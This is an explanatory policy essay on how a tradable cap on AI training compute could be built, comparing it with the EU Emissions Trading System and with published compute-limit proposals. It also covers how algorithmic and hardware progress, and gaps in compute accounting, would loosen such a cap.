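# Tradable allowances for AI training compute: allocation, banking and revision of the cap

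## Compute caps, allowances and how the EU carbon market works

A cap-and-trade scheme for AI training would copy the carbon markets that governments already run. A regulator would fix the total amount of computation that developers may use to train AI models in a given period, divide that total into allowances, and let developers buy and sell them. Nobody has tried this, but the European Union has run a market of the same design for greenhouse gases since 2005. Its lawmakers have had to decide how large the first cap should be, who gets the allowances, whether firms may save them, what to do when the price rises or falls too far, and how to change the cap once firms have made plans around it. Governments designing a compute market would need to work out which lessons from the carbon market apply and which would mislead them.

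The unit of such a market would be the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations that its developer used to produce it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip often used as a unit of computing capacity, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak in 16-bit arithmetic. If a training run gets 40% of that rate, a thousand H100s need about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations.

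These numbers are large but easy to count, and the analogy with carbon depends on that. Joel Christoph points out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026) that cloud companies already log and bill computation by the chip-hour. A regulator who tried to ration "capability" or "danger" instead would first have to argue about how to define them.

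### One allowance through a year

An EU allowance is the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect. Say a power company buys one at auction in the spring of 2025. The auctions take place daily on an exchange, in a single round of sealed bids, and every winner pays the same price. That price averaged €73.43 in 2025, according to *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, a factsheet from the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum of governments interested in carbon markets. The Union Registry, an electronic ledger, records the company as the allowance's holder.

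In the summer the company finds that it can replace some coal-fired output with wind power for €40 per tonne avoided (the costs in this example are invented). It no longer needs the allowance, so it sells it to a cement maker that would have had to spend €120 to avoid the same tonne. Both firms gain, and total emissions stay the same because the number of allowances has not changed. Most of the economic case for trading is that the cap sets total emissions while trading shifts the cuts to the firms that can make them most cheaply.

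By the end of March 2026, the cement maker must report its 2025 emissions, and an independent accredited verifier must have checked the report. By the end of September, it must surrender one allowance for each tonne it emitted, which means returning the allowances to the regulator so that nobody can use them again. If it surrenders too few, it pays a penalty of €100 for each missing allowance, adjusted for inflation since 2013, and the authorities publish its name. It must still buy and surrender the missing allowances, so a firm cannot pay the fine and ignore the cap. It may keep any spare allowances for later years.

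A compute allowance could follow the same calendar. Suppose a regulator caps training compute at 10²⁸ FLOP for the year and issues 10,000 allowances of 10²⁴ FLOP each. One laboratory buys 3,000 of them for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Its researchers then find a more efficient training method and finish the model with 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the laboratory can sell the other 400 allowances to a rival. After the year ends, the laboratory reports the compute it used, an auditor checks the report against data-centre logs and cloud bills, and the laboratory surrenders 2,600 allowances.

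The EU's timing for surrendering allowances would suit a compute cap poorly. The EU collects allowances as late as nine months after the end of the year in which firms emitted the gas. This delay does little damage because a firm that emits a tonne too many can emit a tonne less later. But if a compute cap is meant to keep anyone from training a dangerous model, a fine in September for a run that finished the previous February is of limited use. A regulator might therefore want to collect the allowances before the run starts, and hardware could enforce this. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes chips that would perform only a licensed amount of training and then need fresh permission to continue. Christoph stays closer to the carbon model and relies on random audits and escalating penalties, which are meant to make compliance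 cheaper than evasion.

### The EU scheme since 2005

The EU Emissions Trading System, or EU ETS, began with power stations and heavy industry such as steel, cement, glass, paper and oil refining. Lawmakers added aviation in 2012, aluminium and more of the chemical industry in 2013, and large ships in 2024. The scheme operates in all EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and is linked to the Swiss market. In 2024 it covered 8,704 industrial sites and power stations, 393 aircraft operators and 3,313 shipping companies, by ICAP's count. Together they account for about a third of the EU's emissions.

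The EU carbon market has run in four phases. The first, from 2005 to 2007, was a pilot. The second, from 2008 to 2012, coincided with the EU's first binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. In both phases, each country wrote its own allocation plan, the European cap was the sum of the plans, and firms got nearly all their allowances free. The third phase, from 2013 to 2020, introduced a single EU-wide cap and made auctions the normal way to distribute allowances, though industry still gets many free. The fourth runs from 2021 to 2030.

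The cap stood at 2,096 million tonnes in 2005, 2,084 million in 2013, 1,816 million in 2020 and 1,185 million in 2026. These figures are not strictly comparable, because sectors joined along the way and the United Kingdom left. Since 2013 the cap has fallen each year by a fixed share, the linear reduction factor, of a baseline from the years 2008 to 2012. The factor was 1.74% at first, or about 38 million allowances a year. It rose to 2.2% in 2021 and 4.3% in 2024, and under current law it will rise to 4.4% in 2028. Because the percentage applies to the baseline rather than the previous year's cap, an unchanged factor cuts the same number of tonnes every year, which is a growing share of the remaining cap. In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a slower decline after 2030.

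Emissions from the sectors in the scheme have fallen by more than 50% since 2005, according to the European Commission's July 2026 page *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. Christoph's article gives an older figure of 47%, which covers the period only to 2023, according to another Commission page. Emissions fell by another 1.3% in 2025, according to Commission figures reported in The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises*, and they remain on course for the 2030 target of 62% below the 2005 level.

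None of these numbers measures what the scheme itself caused. ICAP attributes most of the 5.7% drop at power stations and factories in 2024 to the power sector, where wind and solar output grew strongly, and European governments also support wind and solar in other ways. The EU has clearly managed the bookkeeping. Thousands of sites each report their emissions every year, have the report checked by an outsider, and hand over a matching number of allowances. This should be easier for compute. Aguirre expects that verifying a limit would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies, because so few firms make the chips.

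The EU's cap is meant to reduce emissions, eventually to nearly zero, whereas most people who want to limit compute want to slow very fast growth. At least one of their proposed caps would rise every year.

### What a compute cap could limit

People use "compute cap" for rules that do quite different things, and only some of them leave anything to trade.

The cap in the example above limits the total compute that all developers together may use in a year, but not how they divide it. Ten laboratories could each train one model with 10²⁷ FLOP, or one laboratory could buy every allowance and train a single model with 10²⁸, and the total would be the same. The division doesn't matter for carbon, since a tonne warms the planet equally whoever emits it. It may matter for AI if the danger lies mainly in the single most capable model, because trading lets the richest developer carry out a larger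 training run than an equal share of the allowances would permit.

A per-run ceiling forbids any training run above a certain size. It directly limits the size of the largest models but does not limit the number of runs, so total compute can keep rising as more developers train up to the ceiling. It also gives developers nothing to trade, because a laboratory that stops at half the ceiling does not free the other half for anyone else.

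Governments could also cap the stock of chips, which are easier to track than operations because they are physical objects made in a few factories. An H100 that runs all year at 40% of its peak performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations, so a limit on chips implies a limit on compute. This limits training only loosely, because owners decide how to split a chip's time between training and inference (running finished models for customers), and a developer with fewer chips can train for longer. Companies can trade permits to own or produce chips just as they trade carbon allowances.

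A government could combine these rules. Adding a per-run ceiling to a tradable cap on total compute would remove the worst consequence of letting one firm buy all the allowances, and a scheme meant to prevent catastrophes probably needs some such ceiling.

### The proposals

Christoph's proposal is the closest to the EU model. The regulator first decides which training runs count as high-stakes, using compute thresholds and related signs of capability, and then caps their total compute. Developers obtain permits in units of compute, partly through auctions, and may trade them. He would spend the auction revenue on audits, evaluations and safety research of general benefit, particularly in countries that lack them. He does not specify the size of the cap.

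Christoph adds a risk weight to the carbon model. Independent evaluators examine a developer's safeguards, and their findings set a multiplier, *m*, on the number of permits the developer needs. A run that uses compute *C* requires permits for *m* × *C*. A careful laboratory with *m* = 0.5 needs permits for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to carry out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a careless one with *m* = 2 needs permits for 2 × 10²⁶. The appeal is that work on safety saves money. But if every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, the industry could lawfully use twice the compute that the cap names. Christoph has no rule to hold the average multiplier at one, so his cap limits risk as the evaluators judge it, and actual FLOP only indirectly. Compute was attractive to cap because it can be counted, and the multiplier removes much of that advantage.

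He also concedes that "compute is not harm" and that a developer might split a large job into pieces that each stay below the threshold for a high-stakes run.

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, includes tradable permits in a much larger plan. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) uses a story to recommend "Plan A", in which governments delay until 2040 the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 to avoid a race. The participating countries later confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and limit growth in robot and compute production to a factor of four a year. By 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, meaning chips with the combined capacity of that many H100s. Firms want more than this, so permits become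 the expensive part of any expansion, at around $200,000 per robot.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the cap-and-trade scheme as a way to limit growth to one doubling a year, with the proceeds going to a citizens' dividend. The doubling seems to refer to the whole economy, and the factor of four to the production of machines.

Plan A's cap is unusual because its permits would limit how fast compute grows, which the carbon market has never had to do. Quadrupling every year for five years multiplies a quantity by 1,024. Five billion H100s running at 40% of their peak could perform about 6 × 10³¹ operations in a year, about ten million times the training compute of the DeepSeek and OpenAI models mentioned earlier. The plan also keeps a smaller trading scheme in reserve. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains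 that if production of phones and laptops were on course to reach about twice its current level, governments might impose cap-and-trade on consumer chips that could train AI and leave redesigned chips uncapped.

Two other well-known proposals set specific numerical limits but do not include trading. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would have a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper threshold is below the training compute of both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, so developers could not lawfully repeat runs they had already completed in 2025. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these would let developers train more capable models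 without exceeding the FLOP limit.

The ceiling Aguirre proposes in Keep the Future Human is a thousand times higher. Governments would impose hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation that goes into any AI model's output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the speed at which a model runs. Developers would have to report on every model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, at first with good-faith estimates each quarter and later with cryptographic proof. He calls both limits adjustable. Since they apply to each model separately, one developer using less compute doesn't allow another to use more.

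Among the main proposals, Christoph's and Plan A include trading, while MIRI's and Aguirre's do not. Bornstein and Bedi have also modelled a cap-and-trade market for AI. People differ on trading because they fear different things. Anyone who thinks that one sufficiently large training run could cause human extinction has little use for a market in the right to carry it out, whereas someone worried about the pace of the whole industry can let firms decide among themselves who slows down.

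### The political position in late 2026

No government is known to have had a tradable cap on training compute in force by December 2026, but the idea of slowing AI development moved from research papers into ordinary politics that year.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The programmer Simon Willison puts the number of signatures at 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that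 they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one. A cap and a market in allowances would both be among the tools for pacing development, though the statement did not propose either.

Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. President Trump rejected the idea the next day, blaming "negative forces" for raising fears about things that would not happen and saying that the United States had to keep its lead over China. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vice President Vance was a little more open. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the risks but said companies begging the government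 to regulate them reminded him of a Trojan horse. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted Congress to act quickly to slow development.

In *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, St. George (2026) reported in mid-September that Congress was unlikely to vote on AI regulation soon. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought major legislation or global cooperation improbable before a serious incident. An international cap looked even less likely. Hsiao (2026) noted in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that even the executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a limit the United States and China could verify might be unachievable.

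The American government does intervene in the industry. During the summer it used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency, which is roughly the opposite of a cap that firms know years in advance.

Some advocates have meanwhile turned to rules that one country could adopt alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that American developers might have to devote at least 70% of their compute to inference for outside customers and 25% to safety work that they publish. In November Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a limit of 15% on the share of compute that goes to research on making models more capable. In their illustration, a company starts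 at 64%. Neither proposal involves trading, and because both set shares of each company's compute, a company that doubled its chips could double its research. Larsen and Dean estimate that their limit, if it began in January 2027, would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year, which they regard as too little on its own. Their plan begins with regular disclosures of how each company uses its compute, which an independent auditor would verify. A market in compute allowances would need the same figures before it could open.

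## How hardware and algorithmic progress change what a fixed amount of compute buys

Suppose a regulator had reliable figures on every developer's compute and issued allowances for 10²⁸ FLOP each year from 2027. By 2032, developers could train much better models with the same 10²⁸ FLOP. The EU's carbon market has not had this problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whichever year a firm emits it.

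Hardware progress lowers the cost, energy or number of chips needed per operation, while algorithmic progress lowers the number of operations a developer needs to reach a given capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes each with a function. A developer who spends *i* dollars on training gets *b* = *h*(*i*) operations, where *h* depends on the hardware. Those operations yield performance *p* = *a*(*b*), where *a* depends on the algorithms.

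A cap set in FLOP fixes the total compute the whole industry can use for training. Better chips make it less expensive to use up the cap, but they don't let anyone exceed it. Better algorithms raise the performance developers can get from the same compute, whatever unit the cap is set in.

### Cheaper hardware

According to *Chip performance per dollar* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year between 2023 and the end of 2025, after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

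Under a FLOP cap, these gains raise the demand for allowances. An allowance for 10²⁴ FLOP covers the work of about 79 H100s running for a year at 40% of their peak. At the 2025 price of $26,000 a chip, spread over four years, those chips cost a little over $500,000 for the year. After five more years of 49% annual gains, the chips for the same work would cost about $70,000. If a laboratory values the training at $2 million (an invented figure), the most it would pay for the allowance rises from about $1.5 million to $1.9 million, even though the model is no more capable. Whoever holds the allowance collects the saving, and the profit from cheating rises by the same amount.

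A cap on the number of chips would fare much worse. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100, at about 5.5 times the price. If a government had capped the number of chips in 2016 and let owners replace old ones, the cap would now permit roughly 200 times as much compute. A cap on spending would permit about 37 times as much. A cap on electricity would loosen whenever a new chip performed more operations per joule.

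Most of the recent growth in training compute has come from larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and training costs by a factor of 3.5. These figures roughly agree with the chip data, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. A binding FLOP cap would stop this growth whether it came from larger budgets or better chips.

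### Effective compute

To describe what the cap still allows, researchers multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the result effective compute:

effective compute = *q* × *K*

*K* is the cap in FLOP, and *q* is efficiency relative to a base year, in which *q* = 1. If *q* grows by a factor of *g* each year, an unchanged cap is equivalent to *g*ᵗ × *K* base-year FLOP after *t* years. With *g* = 3, a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP is equivalent to 2.4 × 10³⁰ base-year FLOP after five years.

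| Effective compute under an unchanged cap, as a multiple of the first year's | *g* = 2 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| After 3 years | 8 | 27 | 1,000 |
| After 5 years | 32 | 243 | 100,000 |
| Years until it reaches 1,000 | 10 | 6.3 | 3 |

Without revision, MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would eventually permit what Aguirre's 10²⁷ permits today. As the last row shows, that would take ten years if *g* is 2 and three years if it is 10.

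A flat cap would still slow the growth of effective compute. If the training compute of the largest models keeps growing by a factor of 5 a year and *g* is 3, their effective compute grows by a factor of 15 a year. Holding compute flat would reduce that to a factor of 3, which removes about 60% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The share is 70% if *g* is 2 and about 40% if *g* is 10. To stop the growth altogether, a regulator would have to divide *K* by *g* every year. An allowance that a developer saves for a year also buys *g* times as much effective compute when the developer uses it.

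### How fast algorithms have improved

The value *g* = 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) from its number of parameters *N* and the amount of training data *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

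*E* is the error that no model could remove, and the other letters are constants. The researchers replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, even when the actual *N* and *D* stay the same. Because training compute is about 6*ND*, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes *g*, the factor by which the compute needed falls each year, about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. People usually round it to 3. The study covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stages that turn the model into a useful assistant or teach it to reason.

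Researchers who measure capability with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) tend to find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits 179 models and 38 benchmarks onto one scale to compare models that never took the same test. Its main method estimates progress at a factor of 6 a year, ranging from 2 to 50 across model families. Its alternative methods give central estimates of 10 and 20.

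MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher estimate. For each level of capability, the analysis fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with the least training compute so far. The compute required falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and by a factor of 60 on a weighted average. For the following year, MIRI expected a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

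Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. His best guess, counting all stages of training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He adds that the guess might change from day to day.

Other recent work gives lower estimates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets a factor of about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. He gives half the weight to the falling cost of running models, because his subject is how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. His main source for that cost decline is *The Price of Progress* (2025), which finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware leaves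 a factor of about 3 for algorithms.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran new experiments instead of comparing published models. They trained small models with the publicly known methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency rose by a factor of only 1.57 a year.

*g* = 3 is an illustrative value near the middle of the evidence, and it may well be too low for frontier models in 2026. If the true figure were about 10, a cap designed for *g* = 3 would be about ten times too loose after two years.

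### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 over six years, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the data and model size fixed and finds a factor of about 1.6 a year. A regulator has no reason to leave data out, because cleaner text makes a model more capable per FLOP. Here *q* therefore includes better data as well as better model designs and training methods.

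The high estimates also include distilled models, which are small "students" trained on the outputs of a large "teacher". Epoch AI's review cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. If researchers count only the student's compute, this looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency. MIRI's method is especially prone to this error because it tracks the models that used the least compute at each performance level, though Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

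The estimates also rest on small samples and strong assumptions. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that one comparison gives a yearly improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million times. Ho's own 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption may have inflated the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

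Ho also has doubts about his guess of a factor of 10 a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient, but the two designs do not look that different. He thinks that better data explains much of the gap and that some methods save more compute in larger training runs.

### Whether efficiency would keep growing under a cap

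*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured growth in *q* depended on growth in the size of training runs. In the formula *q* × *K*, by contrast, efficiency grows with time regardless of what happens to compute.

Researchers removed the main innovations of the past decade from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the innovations had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7, so anyone who estimates *q* by multiplying published improvements will overestimate it.

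Next they trained models of increasing size with two architectures, the transformer and the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. According to Epoch AI, it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating to typical training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the switch to early transformers. A better balance between model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The product is about 3,360 since 2012, or 2.1 a year. In logarithmic terms, 88% of this gain comes from changes that help mainly at large scale.

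This could help a cap remain effective. If developers could not enlarge their training runs, they would gain little more from the methods that work best at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise concludes from the history that performance would have improved far less without the growth in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if a developer has enough training compute to exploit them. Even a sudden leap in algorithms would then achieve little until compute caught up. Tadepalli converts the factor of 2.6 that does not depend on scale into about 9% a year. At that rate, the compute allowed under a flat cap would be only about one and a half times as effective after five years.

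Designing a cap around 9% would be rash. The experiments stayed below 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions about frontier models extrapolate from them by several orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning and tested no improvements in data. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before his review even though training compute hardly grew, and he attributes this mainly to better data.

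A cap on total compute also leaves the size of individual training runs open. If methods save more compute at larger scale, an allowance is worth more to a developer planning a huge run than to one planning a small run. Trading would then move allowances towards the largest developers and raise the average *q* even while *K* stayed constant, unless a per-run ceiling prevented this.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that *g* depends on the reference method. In their series of ever-larger transformers that use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the saving there is a constant factor of two. A regulator who wants to write *g* into law would also have to name a reference method and a size of run.

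### Old capabilities and new ones

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two results of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment produces a better model, which also helps the developers who already lead.

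The performance effect loosens a cap on total compute, while the access effect weakens any threshold below which developers need no allowances. Epoch AI puts the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a scheme exempted runs below 10²⁴ FLOP, a model as capable as Grok 4 would fit under the exemption after a little under six years with *g* = 3, nine years with *g* = 2, and less than three years with *g* = 10. The dollar cost of training it would fall faster still, because chips also get cheaper. With *g* = 3 and hardware performance per dollar improving 49% a year, the cost would fall by a factof about 4.5 each year.

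Capabilities already spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that frontier performance reached consumer hardware within a year.

Estimates of *g* are disputed, and a regulator would probably need two values, with the higher one for the exemption threshold. The threshold should reflect the high catch-up figures, because a capability is equally dangerous whether a small developer reached it through its own research or by distilling someone else's model. At the factor of 20 that MIRI expects, the compute needed to match Grok 4's capabilities would fall below the 10²⁴ exemption in about two years. For the cap, the rate at the frontier matters more. Ho notes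 that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but does not let the leading developer go beyond that level with the same compute.

Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to reach dangerous capabilities first, so overseeing those investors would address the worst risks for a time. A cap could lengthen that period if it slowed the leaders, but the capabilities they had already reached would still get cheaper.

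### What a count of training compute misses

Pretraining used to account for most of what a model could do. That has changed since 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. After pretraining, developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on this later training with a smaller model. On some benchmarks, early reasoning models improved as much as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute.

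Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at a task, which is technically inference. A regulator who defined training as only the steps that change a model's parameters would not count this compute.

Developers can also use more compute after training ends, which a cap on training would not limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that extra compute when a model is used improves its output, for instance by letting it reason for longer. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

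If training required allowances and inference did not, developers might train larger models on less text and accept higher running costs. They now train many models on far more text than would give the best result per training FLOP, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Patel and Han say that frontier models exceed the most compute-efficient ratio of data to model size by up to 100 times. Allowances would make this extra training expensive.

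Villalobos and Atkinson, whom Tadepalli cites, estimate that developers can cut inference compute by a factor of 10 if they use 10 to 100 times more training compute. If this substitution also works in reverse, developers could make each training allowance go 10 to 100 times as far by using ten times more inference compute. Algorithmic progress at *g* = 3 would take two to four years to produce the same gain. The gain from substitution would come once, soon after the market opened, and could not be predicted from past rates of progress.

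Synthetic data, which is training material that a model has written, causes a similar problem. Generating it is inference, so a count of the new model's training compute leaves it out. The count also leaves out the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. If the teacher's developer surrendered allowances for that compute, the scheme has already counted it. But if the teacher was trained in a country outside the scheme, or before the scheme began, the new model gains capability that no allowance covered.

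### Units and accounting rules

Even a plain count of operations needs a definition, because chips can store the numbers they multiply in 16, 8 or 4 bits (FP16, FP8 and FP4). Fewer bits make a number less precise but let a chip perform more operations per second. An H100 is about twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16.

A cap should count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who switches from FP16 to FP8 then finishes sooner and saves money but needs just as many allowances, as with ordinary hardware progress. A regulator might prefer to count an FP4 operation as a quarter of an FP16 one because it is less precise. Total Processing Performance, which Epoch AI uses to compare chips, weights operations this way by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits. But under a cap weighted like this, a developer who learned to train as well in FP4 as in FP16 would get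 four times as many operations from each allowance, a bigger gain than a year of algorithmic progress at *g* = 3.

Hardware statistics also depend on the number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts performance at 32 bits and notes that modern training may get more from the same chips because it uses faster formats. Pilz and colleagues report that lower-precision support and other specialised features raised price-performance by up to a factor of ten on top of the usual trend.

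A cap on capacity would probably be measured in H100-equivalents, so that replacing old chips with better ones would not loosen it. But converting H100-equivalents into FLOP requires further assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Running all year at 40% of its peak in FP16, it could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁸ operations, nearly twice the annual cap in the example. In FP8 it could perform about twice as many. If its engineers raised utilisation from 40% to 50% of peak, it could perform a quarter more operations with the same chips.

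A regulator must also decide which operations count toward a model's compute. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles, mainly for laws that impose duties on a developer once it passes a threshold. The broadest is to count everything the developer spends on a project, including failed runs, data preparation and training any teacher model. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose reported direct cost of under $6 million left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the model it learned from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would exclude discarded runs and repeated computations. Casper and colleagues object that developers could then move much of their work into the exempt categories.

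One of the principles would exempt the compute behind open models and data that developers got free from others, partly because nobody can reliably trace it. Regulators could still count anything that the same developer had released within about six months, so that a laboratory could not publish a half-finished model and then continue training it without counting the earlier compute. Another principle would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, provided that it did not make the model more capable and that the developer justified the exemption in a report that others could audit.

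The remaining principles allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, require itemised reports, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and call for regular updates, perhaps every three or six months.

These rules need some changes for a market. Adding the teacher's compute to every student's total makes sense when a law applies a threshold to each model, but in a cap-and-trade scheme it would require allowances for the same operations several times. A regulator should instead collect allowances once, from whoever performs the operations, and include failed runs and the generation of synthetic data. The safety exemption is also riskier under a cap, because each exempt FLOP adds to the total that the industry may use, and developers would have a financial reason to describe ordinary research as safety work.

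Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for cost and compute because developers can replace one with the other. Machine-written data is cheap but uses a lot of compute, while data from human experts is expensive but uses almost none. An allowance market has no obvious equivalent to these separate thresholds. Once allowances became scarce, developers would have reason to hire more experts, and the resulting improvement in their models would not count against the cap.

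## Setting the first cap without issuing too many allowances

Once a regulator has decided which operations count, it must choose how many to allow. If it issues more allowances than firms would have used without the scheme (over-allocation), the allowances become nearly worthless and the cap changes nothing. The EU did this in the first phase of its carbon market and again, for different reasons, in the second.

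### The first surplus, 2005–2007

When European governments wrote their first allocation plans in 2004, nobody knew how much carbon dioxide the covered sites emitted. Countries had reasonable figures for their total emissions, but the scheme covered only 30% to 70% of those in each country, and no one had needed data for individual sites before. C2ES (2009), an American climate policy organisation, adds that only a year passed between the law and the start of trading.

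So governments asked the companies for their emissions figures. Ellerman and Buchner's *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (2006) describes a largely voluntary exercise, carried out under severe time pressure and with less checking than desired. Companies knew that their free allowances would depend on their answers, so they had a reason to choose the higher figure when in doubt. Governments then projected emissions for 2005–2007. Grubb and Neuhoff's *Allocation and Competitiveness in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2006) concludes that such projections tend to be too high as well. The governments' plans required cuts of only about 1% from projected emissions, well within the projections' margin of error. The American market in sulphur dioxide had required cuts of more than 50% from past emissions, so an error of a few per cent could not have made its cap meaningless.

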